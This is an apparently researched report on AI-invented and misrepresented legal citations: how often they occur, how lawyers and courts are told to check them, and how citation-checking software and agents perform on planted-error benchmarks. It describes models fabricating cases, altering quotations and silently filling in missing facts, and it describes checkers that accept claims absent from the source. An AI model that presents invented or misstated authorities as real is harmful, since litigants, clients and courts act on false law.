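Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people file 100,000 documents written with AI in a year and 5% of them contain a false authority. If someone notices a tenth of these and half of those reach the database, it gains 250 entries. The next year, use doubles, the share noticed doubles to a fifth, and half of the noticed cases still reach the database. It gains 600 entries, even if the share of these documents with a false authority has fallen by 40%, to 3%.

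Something like this probably happened in 2025, when American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 to 207. The free version of ChatGPT was making fewer errors than it had at first. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 got about a quarter as many citations wrong as GPT-3.5 had. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from the other three factors.

The evidence that AI use in legal work has grown is strong. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

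More people are also suing without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil suits, excluding prisoners' petitions, and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9% afterwards. The study does not prove that AI caused the rise. To look for AI use, Cohen-Sasson scored complaints from two large categories of cases for features typical of AI writing, and measured the method's false-positive rate on complaints from before ChatGPT. After correcting for false positives, 13.9% of the newer complaints that did not use a court's standard form appeared to be AI-written. The flagged complaints had more citations than the others, and so more chances for error.

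Courts and opponents have also had more reason to look for false citations. Bloomberg Government reports that opponents have learned to ask to be paid for the time they spend on these citations, which gives them a financial reason to point them out. Nobody was compiling this database before April 2025, so earlier cases are more likely to be missing.

### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how many filings were written with AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate for those filings. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) instead divides about 955 documented cases by the roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, which gives one in about 42,000. Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, calls such errors extraordinarily rare, but it acknowledges that the count includes only errors that someone caught and that most of the 40 million cases may not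 have involved AI.

These two gaps can change the rate greatly. If 5% of the cases included a filing written with AI, the rate among those cases would be one in 2,100. If courts had also documented only 5% of the cases with errors, the rate would be about one in 105. Both percentages are guesses, but no available data rules them out.

### Reasons to think the true number is far higher

Many errors are never mentioned in a published decision. Clio describes a lawyer who found invented citations in an opposing lawyer's brief and warned him privately. He threatened her with sanctions, then filed a corrected brief about a week later without explanation. A judge may also ignore a false citation because it doesn't affect the result.

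State courts are probably the largest gap. According to the UNC Law Library, about 720 of the American cases in the database in June 2026 came from federal courts and 340 from state courts. Yet state courts receive some twenty million civil cases a year, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, while federal courts receive about 150,000, according to Cohen-Sasson's figures. Many state cases probably involve no written legal argument, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. State trial courts publish few of their rulings, so an error there is much less likely to reach the database.

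*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. The estimate does not apply to law, where an opponent has a reason to attack every citation. But a similar audit of a random sample of court filings would measure the error rate directly, which a list of detected cases cannot do.

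### Reasons to think errors per filing are falling

In July 2025, Charlotin told the American broadcaster NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases, according to MPR News. In November 2026, he told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered", and credited better models and tools for most of the recent decline. Both views can be true, because a list can omit most errors even if few filings contain them.

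His explanation fits the Thai test, in which the strongest models invented almost no statute sections. If more people used AI in 2026 and courts noticed the same share of errors as before, fewer decisions about those errors would mean fewer errors per filing.

The argument is weak where it assumes that courts still notice and write about these errors as often as before. Judges may have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them, and models that invent fewer cases may still misrepresent real ones, which courts are less likely to notice. Charlotin said in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much", so his searches could also have slowed. Invented cases per filing have probably fallen, but the database gives little reason to believe that misrepresented authorities have become rarer too.

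Other observers were more pessimistic before the decline appeared. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit cited the database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Liu and colleagues combined Charlotin's cases with their own and found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations. They argue that cheaper drafting will lead to more filings. Checking could then take more work even if each filing contains fewer errors.

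### Errors that never reach a court

A false statement of law can do harm even if no one cites it to a judge. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that the deadline for a claim has passed, the tenant may never file it.

People without lawyers are especially vulnerable to these errors. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that they tend to leave out important facts or bury them in a long story, and that models handle such questions worse than the clearly written ones in legal tests. It cites an experiment in which models filled in missing details without saying so 41% of the time instead of asking for them. A lawyer might notice the assumption, but people without lawyers are the most likely to prompt such an error and the least able to detect it.

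Official sources can be wrong too. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help business owners follow the rules. In 2024, the news site The Markup found that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which New York law forbids. Business owners have more reason to trust a city website than a general chatbot, and a worker who loses tips this way may never learn that the chatbot's mistake was the reason.

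False legal text can also reach governments through consultants. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a A$440,000 report after admitting it had used generative AI, according to a news story quoted by Willison (2025). The report's errors included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Because the quotation appeared in a policy report rather than a court filing, no opposing party had to answer it and no judge had to rule on it.

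## How lawyers are advised to check text written with AI

Courts and opponents don't catch every false citation, so professional bodies tell lawyers to check AI-written text before sending it out. They mostly describe what the check should establish. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, states in its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) that every case a solicitor cites in court should be genuine and relevant, have a verifiable citation and advance the argument. It leaves the method of checking to the solicitor.

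### The check in order

The usual method starts with the quickest steps:

1. Find the source in a database that is independent of the model. This exposes fabricated cases, statutes and sections.
2. Compare the name, court, date and citation with those on the source. This exposes mismatched names and wrong reporter citations.
3. Read the passage at the pincite. This exposes wrong page and paragraph numbers.
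4. Compare each quotation with the source word for word, and read the sentences around it. This exposes altered words and misleading omissions.
5. Decide whether the source supports the statement, and whether the passage belongs to the holding. This exposes misrepresented authorities.
6. Look up the case in a citator. This exposes decisions that a later court has overruled or reversed.
7. For a statute, find the text in force on the date and in the place that matter for the case. This exposes superseded law and law from the wrong jurisdiction.

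### Tracing the Tinch citation

Anyone who compares the parts of the false citation in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.*, the earlier example of a mismatch, can see that it is wrong. Patricia Bevins claimed that a contaminated cleaning product had injured her, and her lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision called *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.* Judge Baylson's opinion (2025) reports where each part of the citation led.

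| Part of the citation | What the court found |
|---|---|
| *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.* | a 1997 decision of the Supreme Court of North Carolina |
| No. 1712 EDA 2018 (the docket number) | an unrelated criminal appeal |
| 2019 WL 1396975 | *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York |
| Pennsylvania Superior Court, 27 March 2019 | no such case |

Entering the number in Westlaw brings up a real opinion, *Dolberry*. It is dated 28 March 2019, one day after the date given in the brief, so a checker who compared only the dates might accept the citation. The parties and the court clearly differ from those in the brief.

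Searching by name also turns up a real opinion that is easier to mistake for support. *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services, Inc* (1997), from the Supreme Court of North Carolina, opens with Frederick Tinch's accusation that two companies had been negligent. Bevins was suing for negligence too, so a hurried reader might stop there. But the court decided only that Tinch could appeal immediately against a ruling in favour of one of the companies, not whether anyone had been negligent.

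Before calling a citation invented, the checker should look for a typing error that could explain it. Baylson's own opinion cites *Kratz v. American Stores Co.*, a 1948 decision, as 59 A.3d 138, but the third series of that reporter covers only recent cases. The correct citation is 59 A.2d 138, which differs by one character. No such correction fixes the *Tinch* citation, because its name, docket number and Westlaw number belong to three different cases. Baylson thought it looked like an AI hallucination assembled from parts of real cases, though the lawyer never said whether he had used AI.

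The lawyer said he had meant to cite *Ford v. Jeffries* and blamed a "tired, rather than fresh eyed" final proofreading. Tiredness could explain why he missed the error, but not how three unrelated cases ended up in one citation. The opinion also misdates *Ford* as 1997 instead of 1977, so a replacement citation needs the same check as the original.

### Reading the source

Once the checker has the right document, they still need to read it. In a filing in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), the defendant quoted a real case, *Mickey v. Zeidler Tool & Die Co.*, twice in one sentence. The court found that the second quotation was not in the opinion. In another sentence, the defendant claimed that two Michigan cases "both hold" the same thing, but one of them, *Stefanski v. City of Center Line*, did not appear to exist. A checker who looked up only one quotation or case per sentence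 could have missed both errors.

Deciding whether a source supports a statement takes judgement, and careful readers can disagree, as the graders in the study by Magesh and colleagues sometimes did. A second reader is therefore probably more useful for this step than for looking up numbers.

A citator shows how later courts have treated a case, but the rule that case is cited for may come from an older decision, as it did in the Lexis+ AI answer about abortion. The checker has to look up both the cited case and the decision that established the rule.

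A single wrong verb can change the meaning of a statute. The Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024, revised November 2025) warns barristers in England and Wales with the example of *Ayinde*, where "may" in the Housing Act became "requires". Where a statute applies also matters, because section 188(3) of the Act no longer applies in Wales, which has had its own homelessness law since 2015.

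Even after every step of the check, the draft may omit an authority that decides the case, just as the models' German exam opinions omitted most of the provisions they needed. The SRA's code requires solicitors to tell the court about cases and statutes they know of that are likely to affect the outcome. A lawyer who relies on AI for research may not know of them, so the check should include a separate search for law that contradicts the draft.

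### Checking everything or checking by risk

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of US lawyers, explained how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. States adopt their own versions of these rules. According to the ABA, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate need not necessarily review every other contract by hand. Tools designed for lawyers may also need less checking.

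The ABA is stricter about documents for a court. It says that before filing, lawyers must review the model's analysis and citations, and correct false statements, misleading arguments and any failure to cite controlling authority.

The Bar Council calls verification "mandatory" and holds barristers to the same standard whether they use a general chatbot or a specialist legal tool. It cites Magesh and colleagues' study of early commercial tools, but the false quotations in *Farris* came from a newer one. The Bar Council's position is therefore safer for citations than the ABA's allowance for specialist tools.

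The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, published a practice note in October 2026. Rose (2026) reports in *Law Society* that the note tells solicitors to match human involvement to the risk of each use. The SRA also calls for a proportionate approach, but its standard for cases cited in court applies to every cited case. In Australia, the Law Society of NSW (2026) tells solicitors that they must "always thoroughly check" AI output. The Law Society of Ireland (2025) likewise rules out using AI content without independent verification.

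The bodies therefore disagree mainly about work that stays out of court. A sample can show roughly how reliable a tool is, but it gives little information about any particular citation. If one of a brief's eleven citations is false, a lawyer who checks three at random has only a 27% chance of finding it. Even if a lawyer tests the tool on 50 citations beforehand and finds no errors, the tool's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. At that rate, if errors are independent, nearly half of briefs with eleven citations would contain at least one false citation.

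Sampling makes more sense for a large set of contracts, where a lawyer may be looking for a general pattern and can accept a few mistakes. It is a poor fit for legal advice, even advice that never reaches a court, because a false statement of law can still cause a client to miss a deadline.

### Supervision, records and clients

All of these bodies hold the lawyer responsible for the work, and several extend that responsibility to managers. The ABA expects managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained. The SRA holds solicitors accountable for work they supervise, and in June 2026 it extended its supervision guidance to AI, according to the New Law Journal. It received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026. Courts take a similar view. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, for example, faulted a senior lawyer for not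 reading the cases cited in a memorandum by a lawyer she supervised.

The Law Society suggests treating AI output as sceptically as a trainee's work. That may be too lenient for citations. A supervisor can usually assume that a trainee who summarises a case has opened it, and can ask the trainee what it said. A model can write the summary without access to the opinion. The supervisor therefore needs to know that a person has read each case, and can't tell this from a polished draft.

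A record of the check would help. The Law Society of Ontario's *Generative AI* (2025), a checklist for Canadian lawyers, includes "maintain an audit trail". The SRA's notice does not prescribe a log, but the code it quotes requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions. An opinion article, Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), predicts that firms will have to show that they were in control of their systems. For citations, a simple table would be enough if it listed who opened each source, in which database and on what date, and which passage supports the statement. If LoDuca had asked for such a table in *Mata*, Schwartz could not have completed the entry for *Varghese*.

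But a completed table does not prove that anyone read carefully. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) says that neither the SRA nor the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, offers a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight works. One possible test is to put known errors into a draft and count how many the reviewer finds.

Advice about client disclosure and consent varies more. Under the ABA's opinion, lawyers must disclose their use of AI if the client asks, and should consult the client if the output will influence a significant decision. They also need informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. When AI helps to advise clients, the Law Society wants them to understand where it will be used in their matter. It thinks a secure internal system is unlikely to require consent by itself, but any use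 that could breach confidentiality probably does. It also suggests that solicitors encourage clients to disclose their own use of AI, which fits the *Al-Haroun* matter, where the false cases came from the client's research.

### Advice to judges

Judges need to check what the parties file as well as what their own staff write. According to *The Data Brief*, a summary by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, the guidance for judges in England and Wales advises them against using AI for legal research to find new information they cannot verify. The guidance also lists unfamiliar cases and odd citations as signs that a party may have used AI.

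Those signs are useful but don't catch every error. The *Tinch* citation has the normal form for an unreported Pennsylvania decision, and a real case can be unfamiliar to a judge. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more obscure cases than GPT-3.5 did, so unfamiliarity is a weaker sign than it used to be. A misrepresented landmark case would not look suspicious.

In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance to the federal courts. It advised judges and staff to verify all AI output independently and warned against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Both countries' advice calls for judges to check their own text, and the two withdrawn federal orders show why they need to.

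### Does checking use up the time saved?

If a lawyer has to read every case, AI may save little time. Liu and colleagues note that lawyers already cite lack of time as a reason for not checking. Judges have little sympathy for this excuse. One lawyer filed a brief with nonexistent cases at 11 p.m. on the day it was due, and the judge thought a few minutes on Lexis would have been enough to check the citations. According to Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations*, another judge rejected a lawyer's plea that he had too little time before the deadline.

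The estimate of a few minutes covers only checking whether the cases exist. There seems to be no published measurement of how long lawyers take to complete the whole check on AI-written text. As a hypothetical example, if each lookup takes three minutes and reading enough of the opinion takes another fifteen, a brief with eleven citations needs 33 minutes of lookups and two and three-quarter hours of reading, so a lawyer who saved two hours of typing by using the model would lose time overall.

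That comparison is unfair to AI, however, because a lawyer who writes the brief by hand has to read the cases too. The reading adds work only if the model cites false cases or ones the lawyer would not otherwise have read. A false citation can take especially long to deal with, because the checker has to search several databases before concluding that the case does not exist, then find a replacement or drop the argument.

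Lawyers can avoid much of this work by finding and reading the cases first, then giving the model those opinions and telling it to cite nothing else. This leaves fewer unfamiliar sources to check, but lawyers still need to compare the quotations and the description of each case with the opinion, because models can misread text they have been given.

Both the ABA and the Law Society allow lawyers who charge by the hour to bill for time spent reviewing AI output, but not for the time that AI saved. Refusing to use AI would avoid the cost of checking, but in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said that professionals could be sued for negligence for not using it. The Law Society replied that this would depend on what a comparable professional should have done, and that it knew of no existing or planned duty to use AI.

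### Do people check fluent text less carefully?

The Law Society warns solicitors about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. Fluent legal text could encourage it, because a reader who finds ten sound citations has less reason to suspect the eleventh. As models improve, errors become rarer and reviewers get less practice finding them.

This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested from the real cases. The lawyers in *Lacey* and *Concord* overlooked errors, but neither case shows how many they would have missed in a colleague's text. People also missed errors before AI, as the citation errors in older appeal briefs show. Measuring the effect would take an experiment in which lawyers check drafts that contain the same errors but that they believe were written by either a model or a person.

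Most of the documented cases involve invented authorities, which a lookup would usually have exposed, so in many matters people probably did not check at all. A better way to hold a reviewer's attention would help most with the altered quotations and misrepresented cases that remain after a lookup.

### Checking without a subscription

Barristers can use the libraries of their Inns of Court, the professional societies they belong to. The Bar Council notes that these libraries also supply documents. Self-represented litigants have no equivalent library service, and Liu and colleagues point out that these litigants lack access to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

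They could still have exposed the *Tinch* citation without paying. The North Carolina opinion is free online in Harvard's collection, and searching for the docket number on the Pennsylvania courts' free website brings up the criminal appeal. A litigant could not have looked up the Westlaw number on these sites, but would not have needed it to see that something was wrong.

Checking pincites (citations to specific pages) and a case's later history is harder without a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis. Searching for later opinions that mention the case can reveal that a court has overruled it, but finding no such ruling is weak evidence that the case is still good law. Some public law libraries let visitors use Westlaw or Lexis.

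Checking a case would still take legal judgement even if everyone had free access to the text. Someone without training can confirm that an opinion exists and contains a quotation, yet mistake a party's argument or a dissent for the holding. A litigant who cannot find or understand a case is usually better off leaving it out and explaining the facts and the rule in plain words.

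## Software that checks citations

Looking up 40 citations by hand takes two hours at three minutes each. Most of that work is mechanical, and software can do it in about a minute. Software is much less dependable at reading the cited statutes and opinions afterwards.

### From a brief to a list of flags

Software checks citations in much the same order as a person does. It extracts the citations, looks each one up, compares the name and any quotation with the source, and assesses whether the source supports the claim.

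CourtListener's free lookup service shows how the first two steps work. A program called Eyecite scans the text for the pattern of volume, reporter and page. It tidies the abbreviation, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644", and the service then searches for the result among about 18 million citations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* gives examples of the possible outcomes:

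- 576 U.S. 644 leads to one case, *Obergefell v. Hodges*.
- 1 U.S. 200 has the right form, but the database has no case there.
- 33 Umbrella 422 looks like a citation, but the system knows no reporter called "Umbrella".
- 1 H. 150 is ambiguous, because "H." can stand for three reporters and two of them have a case at that volume and page.

The service does not look up statutes, so it would not notice an invented section.

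Case names are hard to compare because lawyers abbreviate them. In *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (LawSites, 2025), the journalist Bob Ambrogi describes uploading one of his own briefs to a checker. The brief cited *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, while the database spells out "United States Department of Justice". The program calculated a similarity of 71.7%, below its threshold of 80%, and marked the correct citation as invalid. A lower threshold would have accepted the citation, but it would also have accepted more names that are wrong.

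An ordinary text search can check quotations if it has the full opinion and allows for brackets and omitted words. The software needs a language model only to judge whether an opinion supports a claim, because no fixed rule can settle that. An agent can also do the whole job, choosing its own searches.

### A test with planted errors

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test of 1,300 short texts, to measure how well agents do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors of their five types in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are the model-written holdings mentioned earlier, most of them false. In all, 1,107 of the test's 4,499 citations are false.

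The researchers tested five models on 390 of these texts, first without tools and then as agents with up to 30 steps per text. An agent could look up a citation, search CourtListener or the web, open an opinion and search inside it. It also kept a running list marking each citation as correct, false or unresolved. They separately tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Opus 4.8 with similar search tools.

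In the table, recall is the share of false passages that the model flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

| Model | Recall without search | Precision without search | Recall with search | Precision with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 25.3% | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 45.9% | 65.0% | 28.9% |
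| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 14.9% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 14.6% | 41.1% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | not tested | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Search helped every model find more errors, but it made three of the five less precise. GPT-5 with search found the most, though about three in five of its flags were wrong. Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors, but three in four of its flags were right. A lawyer checking a draft before filing might prefer GPT-5's results, since a wrong flag only means some extra reading. Claude Code's results would be better for someone about to accuse an opponent of inventing a case.

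With search, GPT-5 found every invented case and mismatched name, 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented holdings. It found only 53% of the wrong pincites, and none of the four other models in the same set-up found more than 51%.

Some of GPT-5's misses had little to do with law. Of those the researchers examined, 37% occurred because it ran out of steps, and 31% because it returned badly formatted output, stopped early or overlooked part of the material. It also wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in 40% of the texts. It averaged 15.3 steps per text, or between four and five per citation, so a brief with 40 citations might need about 175. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

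GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 have successors, which may well do better. The planted errors are also partly artificial. For example, the invented cases cite reporters that do not exist, which makes them easier to spot than invented cases that cite real ones.

### The right case but the wrong page

Results on pincites were poor partly because free copies of opinions often lack page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In one run, GPT-5 was checking a citation to *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09. Looking up page 608 returned nothing, because the case begins on page 599. GPT-5 found the right first page, opened the opinion and confirmed both quotations, but the copy had no page numbers, so it sensibly left the pincite unresolved instead of calling it wrong.

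Models also miss wrong pincites when they can read the cited page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model set-ups a passage from a court opinion or a brief, together with the text of the cited source, and asked whether the source supported the claim. If the citation had a pincite, the models saw only the cited page or pages. When Verma replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document, the models caught 93–100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

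In one example, a court had quoted a 1993 decision about a Trump casino for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the decision describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5, which was supposed to catch such errors, accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that is not on page 371.

Verma attributes such misses to the models treating shared subject matter as support, since two pages of one opinion usually concern the same dispute. But when GPT-5 failed to flag a wrong page for a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. A text search would have caught most of these errors, so a checker should run one before using a model to judge the citation.

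Telling the models to look for the exact words raised the share of wrong pages in court opinions that they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also made them reject sound citations more often. In a small sample, legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the pages labeled wrong may support the claim.

### Real cases that a free database lacks

Software can wrongly flag a correct citation when it is missing from a database. Liu and colleagues had not altered any of the 132 correct citations, mentioned earlier, that CourtListener lacked, so every flag on them was a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. The weaker models seem to have taken a missing entry as proof that the citation was invented, while the stronger ones seem to have checked other sources.

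One of the citations was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, an unpublished ruling from South Carolina. CourtListener had no entry under that number. GPT-5 then searched the web, found a document from another federal case that cites *Walters*, and accepted the citation.

That was the right answer, and the reasoning was fairly safe for a brief written before 2022. The same reasoning is riskier now that real court documents also name invented cases such as *Varghese*. Claude Code looked for the opinion itself and often found it, but it did not confirm the Westlaw number, so it could accept a real case cited with the wrong number.

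Gaps in the index used to check citations can also distort research on how often models invent law. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, had four models answer 100 questions about Ukrainian law and looked up the cited articles in an index built from court decisions. The first index contained about 22,000 articles, and 15–21% of the citations appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later, with a much larger index built from the same court register, the rate for the same answers was 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four models changed.

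Ovcharov then compared the flagged articles with a register of legislation. All 54 articles that the small index flagged were real. The large index flagged only four. Two had numbers higher than the last article in their code, and one was a real article that no court in the index had cited. Ovcharov could not tell whether the fourth had been repealed or invented.

A checker can avoid part of this problem by reporting a third result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) records a legal citation that CourtListener cannot match as "unverifiable" instead of "fabricated". This leaves more citations for a person to check, but it describes the evidence accurately.

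### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly good checker can produce mostly wrong flags, because most citations in a typical brief are sound. Suppose that a brief has 40 citations and two are false. That is 5%, a little below the rate at which GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched cases when drafting. Suppose also that a checker catches 84% of false citations, as GPT-5 did with search, and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, which is an assumption. On average:

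false citations flagged = 2 × 0.84 = 1.68

sound citations flagged = 38 × 0.10 = 3.80

share of flags that are right = 1.68 ÷ (1.68 + 3.80) = 31%

The result depends heavily on how many of the brief's citations are false. The table repeats the calculation for the same checker on other briefs of 40 citations.

| False citations in the brief | False ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
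|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 31% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 74% |
| 20 | 16.8 | 2.0 | 89% |

The checker is still useful for the brief with two false citations. A flag raises the probability that a citation is false from 5% to 31%, and a pass lowers it to about 1%. The lawyer can start with the five or six flagged citations. But if the checker's misses are independent, there is a 29% chance that it will pass at least one of the two false citations, so the lawyer still has to check the rest.

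The assumption that software wrongly flags 10% of sound citations is, if anything, generous to the software. Verma's 14 set-ups wrongly flagged between 4% and 52%, with a median of about 12% in court opinions and 15% in briefs. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false, so GPT-5's precision on that test implies about 40 wrong flags for every 100 sound citations, and Claude Code's implies about six. At those rates, only one in ten of GPT-5's flags would be right in the brief with two false citations, and about one in three of Claude Code's. These estimates are crude because a model can flag several parts of one citation, but they show that precision measured on a test with many false citations does not carry over to an ordinary brief.

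A flag is therefore a reason to look up the cited source, but it is poor evidence for a lawyer who wants to accuse an opponent or for a judge considering a penalty.

### Claims that the opinion does not contain

Removing invented sources still leaves misrepresented ones. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored the citations in long Chinese research reports on whether each source exists, is described faithfully and supports the claim. Feedback on all three points improved the reports more clearly than filtering out nonexistent sources did.

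The third question is the hardest to automate. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on it under favourable conditions, giving them the full text of a decision and one short claim about it. The models had to classify each claim as supported by the decision, contradicted by it or absent from it. The 3,396 claims concern recent decisions of New York's highest court. The researchers had a language model write true claims and then distort them, for example by reversing the outcome, crediting the majority's view to a dissent, or adding a precedent that the decision never cites.

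The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 81% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash also helped prepare the test and seems to have written the claims, which may have given it an advantage.

Overall, the models marked 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not contain. Llama marked 49% of the latter as supported. A model can identify a contradiction from a single sentence, but it has to check the whole document to establish that something is missing. Added precedents were the hardest to detect, with an average accuracy of 72%, which is worrying for a tool meant to catch invented authorities.

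Models can also make mistakes by relying on background knowledge. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence, and models often marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words are not in the decision. A lawyer might well accept the description, so some of the 15.4% is probably harmless. But relying on background knowledge is still risky, because it can also lead a model to approve a correct rule credited to a case that never stated it.

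Different models tended to fail on different claims. There were 290 claims that at least three of the seven models got wrong, but only eight that all seven got wrong, which suggests that a second model could catch many of the first one's errors.

### When none of the answers is right

Demir tried this pairing in *Commit or Abstain?*, using the CaseHOLD questions described earlier, in which a model picks the holding that belongs to a citation. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 questions. In 1,670 of them, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer.

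On these questions, the six generative models still chose a holding between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time.

Demir also tested four decision models, a newer kind that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious, Jev, chose a holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct holding. But it answered "none of these" to 26% of the questions that had one, compared with 4% for Gemini.

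Using two models together gave the best results. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider, gave the same one, and sent the other questions to a person. The table shows the effect as a share of all questions.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | Accepted only if both agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct outcomes | 78.5% | 78.0% |

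Requiring agreement roughly halved the wrong citations and took about 1% more computing. The larger burden is the time people spend on review, which is greater than the table shows. The table counts a review as needless only if the correct holding was among the options, but a person also has to look at the questions where it was not.

The exchange is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. If it is *k* times as bad, the total harm per 100 questions, measured in needless reviews, is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the pair. Demir knows of no measured value for *k*, but a wrong citation that could lead to a sanction is surely more than 1.1 times as bad, so lawyers should prefer the pair. A firm that wants even fewer errors has to accept far more review. With *k* at 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than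 half of the questions to a person.

Demir chose the share of questions without a right answer, 31%, and the share in real research may be different. Agreement between the two models also helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If both learned the same outdated rule, they would agree on it.

### Whether the law is still in force

A checker for statutes must also identify which version applies. It could give the model a record of amendments, but such records are often incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested the effect of incomplete records using internet technical standards, which newer standards replace much as one law replaces another. The study asked four models to review answers that cited a replaced standard.

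With a correct record, the models caught nearly every such answer, as a simple lookup would have done. The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed the standards they replaced as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 errors without any record, by comparing the titles, dates and summaries of the two standards, but caught one with the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine.

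When warned that the record might be incomplete, these three models again caught most of what they had stopped catching, but they also raised false alarms again. Statutes may be harder than these standards, because a legislature often changes a few words of a section instead of replacing a whole document. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about any checker that reports a section as "in force" because its database shows no amendment.

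### Checkers on the market

Several products offer some of these checks. CiteCheck AI, the tool that Ambrogi tried, looks up cases in CourtListener but does not check statutes. In under a minute, it flagged all the invented cases in the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, as well as the false citations that Ambrogi had planted in the brief. But it also marked real cases that had only a Westlaw number as "not found." LawSites describes the extra flags as acceptable in a final safety check, which is reasonable as long as someone follows them up.

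The ABA Journal describes two tools that are part of larger drafting products. Clearbrief works inside Microsoft Word and checks citations to cases and to evidence in the record. Benchly's checker uses fixed rules to look for invented citations and mismatches. Since May 2026, lawyers have also been able to connect Claude and other agents to CourtListener for free, according to the Free Law Project's announcement, *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026).

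Vendors' figures are a poor basis for choosing between their products. When CiteCheck AI launched in 2025, the head of its company cited Stanford research to say that tools from major vendors and leading models may fabricate citations "up to 88% of the time". The figure matches the overall error rate of Llama 2, a 2023 model, when Dahl and colleagues asked it about randomly chosen cases, and many of their questions did not ask for a citation.

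Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use their test to audit checkers before buying one. A small firm could run a similar test by planting a few errors of each type in an old brief whose citations it has already verified. It should also count the correct citations that the tool wrongly flags, which a test containing only errors would not measure.
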